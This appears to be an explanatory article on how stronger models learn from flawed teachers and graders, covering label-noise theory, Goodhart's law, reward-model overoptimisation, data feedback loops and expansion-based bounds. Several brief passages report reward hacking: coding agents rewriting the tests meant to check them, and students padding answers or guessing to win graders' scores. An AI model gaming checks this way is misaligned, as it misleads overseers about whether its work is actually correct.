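# When a stronger AI model learns from a flawed teacher: correcting or amplifying the teacher's errors

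## The problem: training a capable model on an unreliable supervisor

A machine-learning model learns from answers or scores whose source is often wrong. People mislabel photographs, small models mislabel some of the data used to train larger ones, and automatic tests pass programs that do not work. A model more capable than its source may avoid the source's mistakes, repeat them, or make them more often than the source does. The outcome depends on the kind of mistake and on how the training uses the source.

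The *student* is the model in training, such as a large language model being trained as a help-desk assistant. A *teacher* is a flawed supervisor whose labels the student learns to reproduce. Crowd workers who sort photographs into trucks and automobiles are teachers, and so is a small model that marks emails as spam or not spam. A *grader* is a flawed supervisor that scores the student's own outputs. Users act as graders when they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists these buttons among the most common ways of collecting feedback on models in use. Teachers and graders only approximate the *true label*, which is the correct answer, or the *true reward*, which is the real quality of an output.

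The most obvious reason to train on unreliable supervision is money. Careful labels are expensive, so researchers buy cheap ones from non-experts on marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or take them from the text around an image. A survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, puts the reported share of wrong labels in real datasets at 8.0% to 38.5%. For language models, paying more does not solve the problem, because nobody has a formula for what a good answer is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm, and that people's true preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe. People are fairly good at comparing answers, however. Lambert notes that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one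 than to write a good one, though collecting such comparisons properly still costs a developer hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

For some tasks, no better supervisor exists. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that posed the question for language models, describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably check.

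### Imitating labels and optimising scores

Under imitation, the developer takes a fixed set of inputs labelled by the teacher and trains the student to assign high probability to those labels. Under score optimisation, usually done with reinforcement learning, the student instead generates its own outputs, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The student's *base policy* is its distribution over outputs before this training starts.

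The difference matters because a teacher's mistakes are fixed before training begins, while a grader's mistakes depend on what the student submits. If a grader overrates one in a thousand of the base policy's outputs, it looks excellent when measured on that policy. But if training then makes the overrated kind of output common, the same grader may be wrong about most of what it scores.

Many training pipelines combine both uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and a language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is first a student of the human labellers and then the language model's grader. It can copy the labellers' biases, such as a preference for confident phrasing, and then reward the language model for satisfying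 them.

Wang and colleagues also describe two other kinds of grader. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model replaces the human annotators, and its blind spots pass into the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program grades the output, using a unit test for code or an answer checker for mathematics. But a checker that tests only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess, even when the reasoning before it is invented.

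### Correction, inheritance and amplification

When a student model learns by imitation, the baseline for its errors is the teacher. The student *corrects* an error if it makes the error less often than the teacher, *inherits* it if about as often, and *amplifies* it if more often. A grader only scores answers and doesn't produce any to compare with the student's, so under score optimisation the baseline is the base policy. Amplification then means that the model makes the error more often after training against the grader than before.

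A student can correct one kind of teacher error while amplifying another, so the two terms apply to each kind of error separately. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show trucks from the front. It labels 60 of those trucks as automobiles and mislabels 90 of the other 900 pictures at random, for an overall error rate of 15%. If the student learns to give each kind of picture the teacher's most common label for it, it gets those 900 pictures right, because their most common labels are correct. But it labels all 100 front-on trucks as automobiles. The student's overall error rate is 10%, lower than the teacher's, while its error rate on front-on trucks is 100%, up from the teacher's 60%. Overall accuracy correctly shows an improvement but hides the amplified error.

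The standard measure for imitation, the *performance gap recovered* defined by Burns and colleagues, also uses overall accuracy. It is calculated from the accuracy of three models: the teacher, the student trained on the teacher's labels, and the same student model trained on true labels, which serves as the ceiling.

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weakly trained student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on true labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

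If the teacher scores 60%, the student trained on true labels scores 90%, and the student trained on the teacher's labels scores 75%, the result is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 50%. Zero means the student did no better than its teacher, and 100% means the flawed labels worked as well as true ones. A student worse than its teacher gets a negative value. When a student trained only on a weaker teacher's labels becomes more accurate than the teacher, the value is positive, and researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*.

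The ratio doesn't show how large the gain was or which errors remain. A student at 89%, between a teacher at 88% and a ceiling of 90%, also recovers 50% of the gap, but it gains only one point. If the photograph student above could have reached 95% with true labels, its recovery would also be 50%, even though it still gets every front-on truck wrong.

### Random and systematic error

The scattered errors in that example are *random errors*, which don't depend on the content of the example, as when a worker's finger slips. The truck errors are *systematic errors*, which recur on examples that share some feature, so a student can learn them. Research on label noise has three standard models, which differ in how much the error depends on the example. Their starting point is a table of probabilities, $T_{ij} = p(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i)$, where $T_{ij}$ is the chance that an example whose true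 class is $i$ gets the label $j$.

Under *uniform* (or symmetric) noise, a label is wrong with a fixed probability τ, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, so with $c$ classes each of them has probability $\tau/(c-1)$. Under *class-dependent* (or asymmetric) noise, some confusions are more likely than others. In Song and colleagues' example, a dog is more likely to be mislabeled as a cat than as a fish. Every dog still has the same chance of being mislabeled. Under *instance-dependent* noise, the probability also depends on the picture, $p(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i, x)$, so a dog photographed from behind in poor light is more likely to be mislabeled than one facing the camera.

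At the time of Song and colleagues' survey, most methods for handling noisy labels assumed that errors don't depend on the individual picture, because instance-dependent noise is hard to model. Real teachers' errors do depend on the picture. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes whose correct labels are known. Three workers labelled each image. About 18% of the labels in each of the three resulting sets were wrong, and taking the majority label cut the error rate to 9.03%.

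That improvement is smaller than it would have been if the workers had erred independently and uniformly at those rates. Majority voting would then have left only about 6% of the labels wrong, and all three workers would have agreed on about 56% of the images, rather than the 60.27% on which they did agree. The errors therefore cluster on particular classes or images, where extra labels help less. Workers confused trucks with automobiles far more often than other pairs, at rates that Wei and colleagues put at roughly 25% to 30%. Noise that depended only on an image's class could explain this, but it could not explain the paper's statistical tests, in which the pattern of confusion also varied with the image's features.

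In a companion dataset with 100 classes and one worker per image, 40.20% of the labels were wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. A student that learned the most common label for each of those classes would amplify the error, as with the front-on trucks.

Other kinds of teacher also make instance-dependent errors, meaning errors that depend on the example being labeled. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats instance-dependent noise as the better model of real annotation errors in medical image classification. Burns and colleagues describe the errors of a weaker language model used as a teacher as instance-dependent too, and much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

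### Goodhart's law and its variants

*Goodhart's law* describes one way graders fail. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version of the law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In model training, the measure is the grader's score, and optimisation applies the pressure.

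Several mechanisms hide under the one name. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- In *regressional* Goodhart the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. The top-scoring answer out of a thousand is partly good and partly lucky in the reward model's scoring errors.
- In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes into a range where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. A reward model that saw longer answers win throughout its training data goes on rewarding length, and the student drifts towards answers too long to be useful.
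- In *causal* Goodhart the measure and the goal go together without the one producing the other, so acting on the measure leaves the goal where it was. Informative answers tend to be long, the reward model takes length as the sign of quality, and the student pads its answers without adding information.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with goals of its own exploits the measure. A coding agent rewrites the tests that were there to check its program.

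Length appears twice because the same feature can fail in two ways. In the extremal case, longer answers were better up to a point, while in the causal case, length did not itself make answers better. Both examples come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which applied the four variants to reward models.

The variants of Goodhart's law differ a lot in severity. If true quality and scoring noise are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, half of any rise in the score reflects a real improvement in quality. Regressional Goodhart of this kind reduces the gain from optimisation but does not eliminate it, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it cannot by itself produce *overoptimisation*, where the score still rises while true reward falls. They expect extremal effects to be the main cause of that. *Embedded Agency* (2019)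 compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. Gao and colleagues thought the models they trained in 2022 were too weak to produce adversarial effects, but by 2026 Wang and colleagues were listing test rewriting as a typical pattern in coding agents.

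### Measuring optimisation pressure

Researchers can measure how much a grader influences a model's output. The simplest case is *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model writes N answers to one prompt, the grader scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. The grader has no influence when N is 1 and a great deal when N is 1,000, where any kind of answer it overrates has a thousand chances to appear.

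The more general measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which tracks how far the trained model π has drifted from the base policy π₀. Take an output that the trained model writes. Divide the probability that the trained model gives it by the probability that the base policy gives it, and take the logarithm. The average over many outputs is the divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)\right]$$

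The KL divergence is zero when the trained model and the base policy behave identically, and large when the trained model favours outputs that the base policy rarely produced. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point.

For best-of-N, the usual formula for the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. This gives about 0.2 nats for N = 2, about 6 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000, so going from 6 to 10 nats takes sixty times as many samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is actually an upper bound. In one of its examples, the divergence approaches log 2, about 0.7 nats, as N grows. This happens when a base policy has only two equally likely answers, because the most any grader can do is pick the same one every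 time.

KL divergence from the initial model, measured in nats, is also a poor basis for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further in KL than best-of-N does, both when it improves performance and when it overoptimizes.

### What the training loss rewards

Under imitation, the training loss measures how much the student disagrees with the teacher, regardless of which one is right. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, a student that answered every question correctly would disagree with it on 40% of them, and the loss would count each disagreement as a mistake. It would count no mistakes for a student that copied all the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. The strong model could therefore end up imitating the errors, as Burns and colleagues put it, "since that is what we would naively train it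 to do".

A more capable student does not obviously do better, because a student that can learn the task can also learn its teacher's mistakes. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks fitted an entire training set no matter what share of its labels was corrupted, and then did badly on new data. Random errors are easier to deal with because a network can only memorise them one by one, and the true label usually remains the best guess at the teacher's answer on a new example. Systematic errors carry over to new examples, where the best guess at the teacher's answer may be an incorrect label. If the teacher is a model that always gives the same input the same label, all its mistakes are a function of the input and so learnable in principle. Burns and colleagues similarly expect that, with infinite training data, a student trained simply to fit a weak model's labels would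 imitate that model perfectly, giving a performance gap recovered of zero.

Training a model to maximise a score has a similar problem. A model that can find better answers can also find answers that only score better, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

A student model can correct its teacher's errors because training never quite reaches its objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the shortfall into approximation error (the model cannot represent the ideal function), estimation error (the data are a finite and imperfect sample) and optimisation error (the search for the best parameters stops short). The paper treats the shortfall as a danger, since no developer gets exactly the model that the objective describes. When the teacher is flawed, however, the shortfall can help, because the objective describes a perfect copy of the teacher and a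 student can only outperform the teacher by departing from that copy.

The student model should depart from the teacher's labels only where they are wrong, since failing to match correct labels makes it worse. Burns and colleagues hoped this was possible because a pretrained language model should already have a good internal representation of many of the tasks, so the teacher's labels need only draw out a skill the model already has. The student may then learn the task more easily than the teacher's errors.

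## Theory: when correctly labelled neighbours outvote an error

The classical explanation of how a student can outperform its teacher assumes that the teacher's errors are random. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of past searches. Occasionally a result is wrong because the searcher missed a smuggler's stash or found contraband that someone else had hidden in an innocent traveller's luggage. In their model, each label has the same probability η of being wrong, independently of the traveller and the other labels.

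The official chooses from a finite list of N candidate rules, one of which is right. With perfect labels she could discard any rule that a single example contradicts. With noisy labels that would soon discard the right rule too, so Angluin and Laird's learner keeps the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose a rule is wrong about a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or because the rule is right and the label wrong. The total rate of disagreement is

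$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

For the right rule d is zero, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels. As long as η is below one half, every worse rule disagrees with more. A rule with error ε trails the right one by ε(1 − 2η), so noise narrows the gap between the rules without changing their order. Detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many examples, which is why the gap enters the required sample size squared:

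$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

With that many examples, the chosen rule has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner doesn't need to know η exactly, because any upper bound below one half can replace it in the formula.

Random noise therefore multiplies the number of examples the learner needs by 1/(1 − 2η)². The factor is about 6 when 30% of labels are wrong, 25 at 40%, 100 at 45% and 2,500 at 49%. At 50% the labels carry no information. Above 50% the term 1 − 2η turns negative and the ranking of the rules reverses, so the learner favours rules that are wrong about more travellers, and extra examples make it more likely to choose them.

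This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Angluin and Laird contrast their model with one in which an adversary chooses the corrupted examples and their labels. Kearns and Li showed in 1987 that no learner in that model can reduce its error to ε if the share of corrupted examples is ε or more. An official who would settle for 80% accuracy can cope with random mistakes in 40% of searches, given enough searches, but not with an adversary who controls 20% of them.

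### Noise that differs between classes and examples

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, let the two classes have different noise rates. Write ρ₊ for the chance that a truly positive example gets a negative label, and ρ₋ for the reverse. They show that the classifier which best predicts the noisy labels answers "positive" when the true probability of a positive exceeds

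$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}-\rho_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

If the two error rates are equal, the threshold is one half, as it is for clean labels, but it moves if they differ. Suppose a teacher marks 40% of spam as legitimate and never makes the opposite mistake. The threshold is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, so a student that fits these labels perfectly will let through an email that is 80% likely to be spam. The student will still catch emails that are certainly spam, because most of their labels are right. Error rates below one half therefore guarantee an unchanged classifier only if the true label is certain or the two rates are equal.

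A developer who knows the noise rates can undo the shift by reweighting the training loss. In the spam example, the loss should give a weight of 0.7 to a mistake on an email labelled as spam and 0.3 to a mistake on one labelled as legitimate. On a synthetic dataset with 40% of its labels corrupted, Natarajan and colleagues' corrections still gave accuracy above 88%.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) covers any number of classes and lets the noise vary from one input to the next. Its central quantity, the *relative signal strength*, is the most likely label's lead over its rivals under the noisy labels, divided by its lead under the true ones. Suppose an example certainly belongs to class 2, and its noisy label is class 1 with probability 0.3, class 2 with probability 0.6 and class 3 with probability 0.1. The noisy lead is 0.3 and the true lead is 1, so the strength is 0.3.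 For two classes with a certain true label, the strength is 1 − 2η. The data needed grow with the inverse square of the strength, which in the two-class case gives the classical factor of 1/(1 − 2η)².

The strength is zero wherever the most likely noisy label isn't the true one. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method trained only on noisy labels can guarantee better than random guessing on such inputs. They also prove that simply training on the noisy labels as if they were clean is close to the best possible method in the worst case. To test this approach on CIFAR-N, the CIFAR images with crowd workers' labels, they fitted a linear classifier to features from a network trained without labels. They reported the best results at the time.

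With more than two classes, the correct label doesn't need a majority to win. If it appears 40% of the time and the other 60% of labels are scattered across nine wrong classes, it is still the most common label by a wide margin. The student fails when a single wrong label appears more often than the right one.

### One student, two groups

Real teachers label some kinds of example more accurately than others, so the same student can be below the threshold on some kinds and above it on others. Suppose a teacher labels two groups of examples. Group A makes up 90% of the examples, and the teacher errs at random on 30% of them. Group B makes up the other 10%, and the teacher errs on 60% of them. The teacher's overall error rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33%.

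| | Error on group A | Error on group B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| Student that learns the most likely label | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Student that reproduces the proportions | 30% | 60% | 33% |

As with the front-on trucks, the student that learns the most likely label rounds to the more common label, which corrects the errors on one group and amplifies those on the other.

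With more data, the error rate falls in group A and rises in group B. Suppose the student takes the majority of 11 labels for essentially the same example. In A the majority is wrong about 8% of the time, down from 30%, while in B it is wrong 75% of the time, up from 60%. With 101 labels, the majority in A is almost never wrong, and in B it is wrong 98% of the time.

The rounding student even has a lower training loss than a student that answered every question correctly would. It disagrees with 31% of the teacher's labels overall (30% in A and 40% in B), while the fully correct student would disagree with 33%.

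The rounding student makes fewer mistakes overall than its teacher only while B makes up less than about 43% of cases. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analyse a related imbalance, in which a minority group's share of the teacher's own training data can differ from its share of the examples the teacher labels for the student. When the two shares are equal, the student always beats the teacher, given enough labels. The gain shrinks with the square of the difference between the shares and can disappear.

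### Students that reproduce the proportions

A student can also draw its answers at random, in the proportions it saw during training, instead of rounding. A language model does this when it samples its next word. In the two-group example, such a student errs on 30% of A and 60% of B, so it inherits both kinds of error.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied how the choice between giving the most likely label and sampling a label matters when a model's outputs end up in its successors' training data. They give the example of photographs of women in healthcare that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A classifier that always gives the most likely label calls every woman a nurse. If users post those labels online and a developer scrapes them to train the next version, doctors become rarer in the data. A model that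 samples still calls two thirds of the women nurses, so the data stay roughly the same.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *consistently calibrated*, with error δ, if a model trained that way reproduces the bias of its training labels to within δ on average, whatever those labels are. The bias can be any chosen statistic, such as the share of pictures labelled "nurse". In each round of their set-up, people add m newly labelled examples, users of the current model add k examples with its labels, and the developer retrains on everything so far. If the calibration error doesn't grow as the dataset grows, the model's bias never drifts from that of the human data by more than

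$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The fraction in the bound comes from a rough argument. Suppose the drift settles at some value b. The model labels a share k/(m + k) of the new data with a drift of b, and humans label the rest with no drift. The training data as a whole therefore drift by bk/(m + k), and the next model adds at most δ. Setting b equal to the sum of these two terms and solving gives the bound. If the model labels four out of five new examples and δ is 2 percentage points, the drift stays within 10 points however many rounds follow.

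In experiments, the outcome depended mostly on the size of δ. Taori and Hashimoto first trained image classifiers on a dataset in which half the pictures were dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 points. This classifier always gives its top label and never samples, but its stability is consistent with an earlier finding that networks which fit their training set exactly behave rather like samplers on images they are unsure about. Because the dataset was growing, overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points over the same 90 rounds, so here too average accuracy improved while the bias got slightly worse.

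Gender labels were much less stable. For activities in which most of the people photographed were women, about 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. With δ at 20 points and a multiplier of 5, the bound allows a drift of 100 points, so it doesn't exclude any outcome. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" for 97% of these pictures. In categories where most subjects were men, the predictions moved towards "male".

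For text, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, and compared two ways of generating text from it. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the likely candidates, while beam search looks for the most probable continuation. They counted quotation marks as a symptom of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which was more than the bound predicted. When they deliberately overfitted the model by training it for five times as many passes over the data, the final count with beam search was only 0.8.

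A student that samples labels in the teacher's proportions does not amplify the teacher's errors on group B, but it also keeps the 30% error on group A that rounding would have removed. Sampling is therefore a poor choice for a developer whose teacher is usually right, unless the model's outputs will feed back into training many times or the errors on B are the ones that matter.

### When the teacher is a model, its errors are not random

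The discussion so far treats each example's label as a draw from a probability distribution. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that a teacher model doesn't behave this way. Unless the developer samples the model's outputs, its errors are a fixed function of the input, so the chance of a wrong label on any particular input is either 0 or 1.

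This removes the basis of the classical guarantee. The teacher's errors are not independent coin flips, and the error rate is below one half at every point only if the teacher makes no mistakes. Zhu and colleagues' theorem still holds formally, but the signal strength is zero on exactly the inputs that the teacher gets wrong, so the theorem guarantees only a student about as bad as its teacher. Lang and colleagues also examine an earlier bound for students trained on simple labelling rules. If a rule errs on a share α of the examples it labels, the bound on the student's error is 4α(1 − α). For a rule with an error rate of 11%, that is 39%, far higher than the error of students in practice.

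If the teacher always mislabels the same 30% of group A, the two-group example still works only if the student can't distinguish those examples from the rest of the group. The errors are then effectively random for the student, and rounding removes them as before. But a capable student may well be able to distinguish them. So a theory of correction has to explain what stops the student from learning the teacher's function exactly, which depends on the student and on how the examples relate to one another.

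### Neighbours and expansion

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, had already worked out a theory of this kind for self-training, in which a new model learns from the labels of an earlier one. It starts from the idea that every example has neighbours. Two photographs are neighbours if small alterations, such as cropping or a slight change in the pixels, can turn them into the same picture. Wei, Shen and colleagues assume that neighbours nearly always share the same true label. They also assume *expansion*, which means that any small set V of examples from one class has a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(V)$ at least c times as probable as V itself, with c greater than 1:

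$$P(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P(V),\,1\}$$

Suppose a teacher mislabels 10% of cat pictures, and c is 3. The mislabelled pictures and their neighbours then make up at least 30% of all cat pictures, so at least 20% are correctly labelled neighbours of a mislabelled one. The student is trained to match the teacher's labels and to give neighbours the same answer. When a mislabelled picture has correctly labelled neighbours, the student can't do both. It has to override some labels, and it matches more of the teacher's labels if it overrides the wrong ones, because the correctly labelled neighbours outnumber them.

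Expansion has to hold among all the pictures that could occur, because the pictures in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. To check whether this assumption was realistic, Wei, Shen and colleagues used an image generator as a stand-in for the full population and searched its output for correctly classified neighbours of misclassified pictures. These neighbours were much closer than the nearest pictures in a training set of 100,000.

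However, the theory requires the student to give the same answer to an example and all its neighbours, for nearly all examples. This is a strong requirement, and ordinary training doesn't enforce it. Lang and colleagues set out to relax it and to cover teachers that leave many examples unlabelled.

They take one class at a time, say negative film reviews, and split the reviews that the teacher labelled into good ones, which it labelled correctly, and bad ones, which it got wrong. The bad share is α. The theorem then needs three definitions:

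- The *neighbourhood* of an example is a set of similar examples. For a review, it can be the set of its fluent paraphrases.
- A student is *robust* at an example if it gives all the neighbours the same answer as the example itself.
- The good examples *expand* to the bad ones at rate c if any large enough set of good examples has neighbours throughout the bad set. A set that makes up a share p of the good examples must have neighbours among at least a share cp of the bad ones.

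Expansion only has to hold for sets of good examples on which some student of the given type is both right and robust. This assumption is weaker than requiring expansion for every set, and it lets researchers test the assumption on a finite sample.

Suppose the teacher labelled 800 of 1,000 negative reviews correctly and 200 wrongly, and c is 0.8. A student that mostly agrees with the teacher will be right on most of the 800. Suppose it is both right and robust on 720 of them, or 90%. By expansion, those 720 have neighbours among at least 72% (0.8 × 90%) of the 200 wrongly labelled reviews, which is 144. Because the student is robust on the 720, it gives those 144 neighbours the same answer, which is correct because all the reviews are negative. The student is therefore right on at least 864 of the 1,000 reviews. Its error is at most 13.6%, compared with the teacher's 20%, even though it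 never saw a correct label for any of the 144.

A perfect copy of the teacher can't satisfy these assumptions. If the copy gets a review right and is robust on it, none of that review's neighbours can be bad, because the copy would answer a bad neighbour wrongly and so differently. The set of all such reviews therefore has no neighbours in the bad set. Expansion forbids this for any large set, so a perfect copy must answer at least one neighbour differently for most of the reviews it gets right. This formalizes the intuition that a robust student can't fit a teacher's mistake without also making mistakes on the examples around it.

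### The bound, term by term

Lang and colleagues turn this argument into a bound on the student's error within the class. Write f for the student, y for the true labels and ỹ for the teacher's:

$$\mathrm{err}(f,y) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y}) \;+\; \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right) \;+\; \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,P(f\text{ not robust})$$

- $\mathrm{err}(f,y)$ is the share of examples on which the student is wrong. A developer without true labels can't measure it.
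- $\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y})$ is the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher. Training tries to make this small, and a developer can measure it.
- $\alpha(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c)$ is the teacher's error rate, reduced by expansion. With c at zero the full α is added, which gives a bound that needs no theory: a student that disagrees with the teacher on 5% of examples, when the teacher is wrong on 20%, is wrong on at most 25%. At c = 2/3 the term vanishes, and above that it is negative.
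- The last term is a penalty for examples on which the student is not robust. The multiplier is 0.25 when the teacher errs on 10% of the class, but 4 when it errs on 40%, so a bad teacher needs a much more consistent student.

The theorem applies only if the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher or changes its answer between neighbours is at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4, which is 32% in the example with 1,000 reviews. If the student never changes its answer between neighbours, the bound guarantees correction whenever it disagrees with the teacher on less than 1.5cα of examples, here 24%. A student with no mistakes would disagree on 20%.

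This theory also has a threshold of one half, but here it applies to each class. The theorem requires α to be below one half, so the teacher must be right about most examples of each class. Lang and colleagues also allow the examples to be divided more finely than by class, as long as all the examples in each part have the same true label. If group B from the earlier example were its own part, with a teacher error of 60%, the theorem would guarantee nothing about it.

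Strict robustness is still hard to satisfy, because a single odd paraphrase that changes the student's answer makes the student non-robust at that review. Lang and colleagues therefore prove a version for students that give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours. If a random neighbour changes the student's answer 2% of the time on average, then at most 20% of examples can have more than a tenth of their neighbours answered differently. This version needs a stronger expansion condition, which must still hold after removing a small fraction of the links between neighbours, so that it doesn't depend on a few rare paraphrases.

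### The film-review test

Lang and colleagues tested whether expansion occurs in real data using IMDb film reviews and a very simple teacher. The teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. It labels only about 6% of reviews and mislabels some of them, such as one that calls the film "an incredible burden". The student is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

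To measure expansion, they had to produce neighbours, so they had a paraphrasing model rewrite a review without either of the two words and then had GPT-4 rewrite the result with the opposite word from the original. For example, "incredible burden" became "a horrible burden", which the teacher labels correctly. They then computed the bound from a tighter version of the theorem and compared it with the student's actual error.

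| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Teacher's error α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The theory's bound on the student's error was below the teacher's error only for the class of reviews where the student improved on the teacher. On negative reviews, where expansion was high, the student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes, with an error of 0.04 against the teacher's 0.11. On positive reviews, expansion was lower and the teacher was worse. The bound was 0.37, above the teacher's error of 0.33, and the student's error was 0.35.

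The type of student mattered as much as the labels. Lang and colleagues also trained a classifier whose only input was which words a review contains. It copied the teacher exactly on the reviews the teacher had labelled and classified all the others as negative, so its overall accuracy was 50.1%. The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8% with the same labels and 89.4% when trained on true labels. Most of the 81.8% comes from reviews the teacher had not labelled. Lang and colleagues explain this with a companion theorem, in which the student's answers on unlabelled examples come from their labelled neighbours.

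The same measurements can be compared with the theorem of Wei, Shen and colleagues, which requires expansion in the opposite direction, from the teacher's mistakes to its correct labels. In Lang and colleagues' translation of that theorem, the expansion rate must exceed α/(1 − α). The older theorem would therefore apply to negative reviews, where the measured rate was 0.17 and the requirement 0.12, but not to positive reviews, where the rate was 0.32 and the requirement 0.49. Lang and colleagues' own theorem gives a bound for both classes, although the bound for positive reviews is too weak to show any correction.

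Two classes in one dataset are weak evidence, and the errors in the table are the worst of five training runs. On average, the student was right on 69.1% of the positive reviews that the teacher had labelled, slightly more than the teacher's 67.1%. The runs varied by 4.6 points, so the student seems to have inherited the teacher's errors on positive reviews. The evidence that it corrected errors on negative reviews is stronger, because it averaged 95.5% there against the teacher's 89.5%, and the runs varied by only 1.4 points.

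The expansion figures are estimates and could be too high or too low. The theorem depends on the set that expands least, but finding that set exactly is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues instead retrained the student on five random subsets of the data and took the lowest value they saw. This may overstate expansion by missing sets that expand less. Their paraphrasing procedure finds only some of each review's neighbours, which understates expansion. They also left the penalty for non-robust examples out of the computed bounds. If the student were non-robust on a tenth of the negative reviews, the bound for that class would rise from 0.05 to about 0.07, still below the teacher's error.

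The choice of teacher probably helped most, because a rule that looks for two words makes mistakes that a paraphrase can remove by swapping one word. Nearly every mislabelled review therefore has correctly labelled neighbours. When a weaker language model misjudges a sarcastic review, a paraphrase that keeps the sarcasm may well mislead it again. The mislabelled review would then have mostly mislabelled neighbours, expansion would be low, and the theorem would guarantee little. *Trust Functions* (2026) sums up the theory in similar terms, reporting that students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data makes correction possible.

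*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applied the bound outside text, to a model that outlines cell nuclei in images of brain tissue and was trained on labels from an automatic method. The student made fewer errors than its labels contained. Its error of 0.17 was below the bound of 0.32, which is consistent with the theorem. But because the bound was almost twice the observed error, this is a much weaker test than the one on negative film reviews.

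## Theory: which of the teacher's errors the student can represent

In the film-review test, the student that saw only which words a review contained copied the teacher's rule, while the SentenceBERT student departed from it and did far better. Another line of theory explains this kind of difference by which of the teacher's errors lie within the set of functions the student can represent. This explanation requires no assumption about neighbours.

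### Training as projection

The simplest case is a model that predicts a number, such as the price of a house, and is scored by its squared error. A model's predictions for all possible inputs form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per input. The mean squared difference between two models' predictions is proportional to the squared distance between their points. The true values form another point in this space, and so do the teacher's labels.

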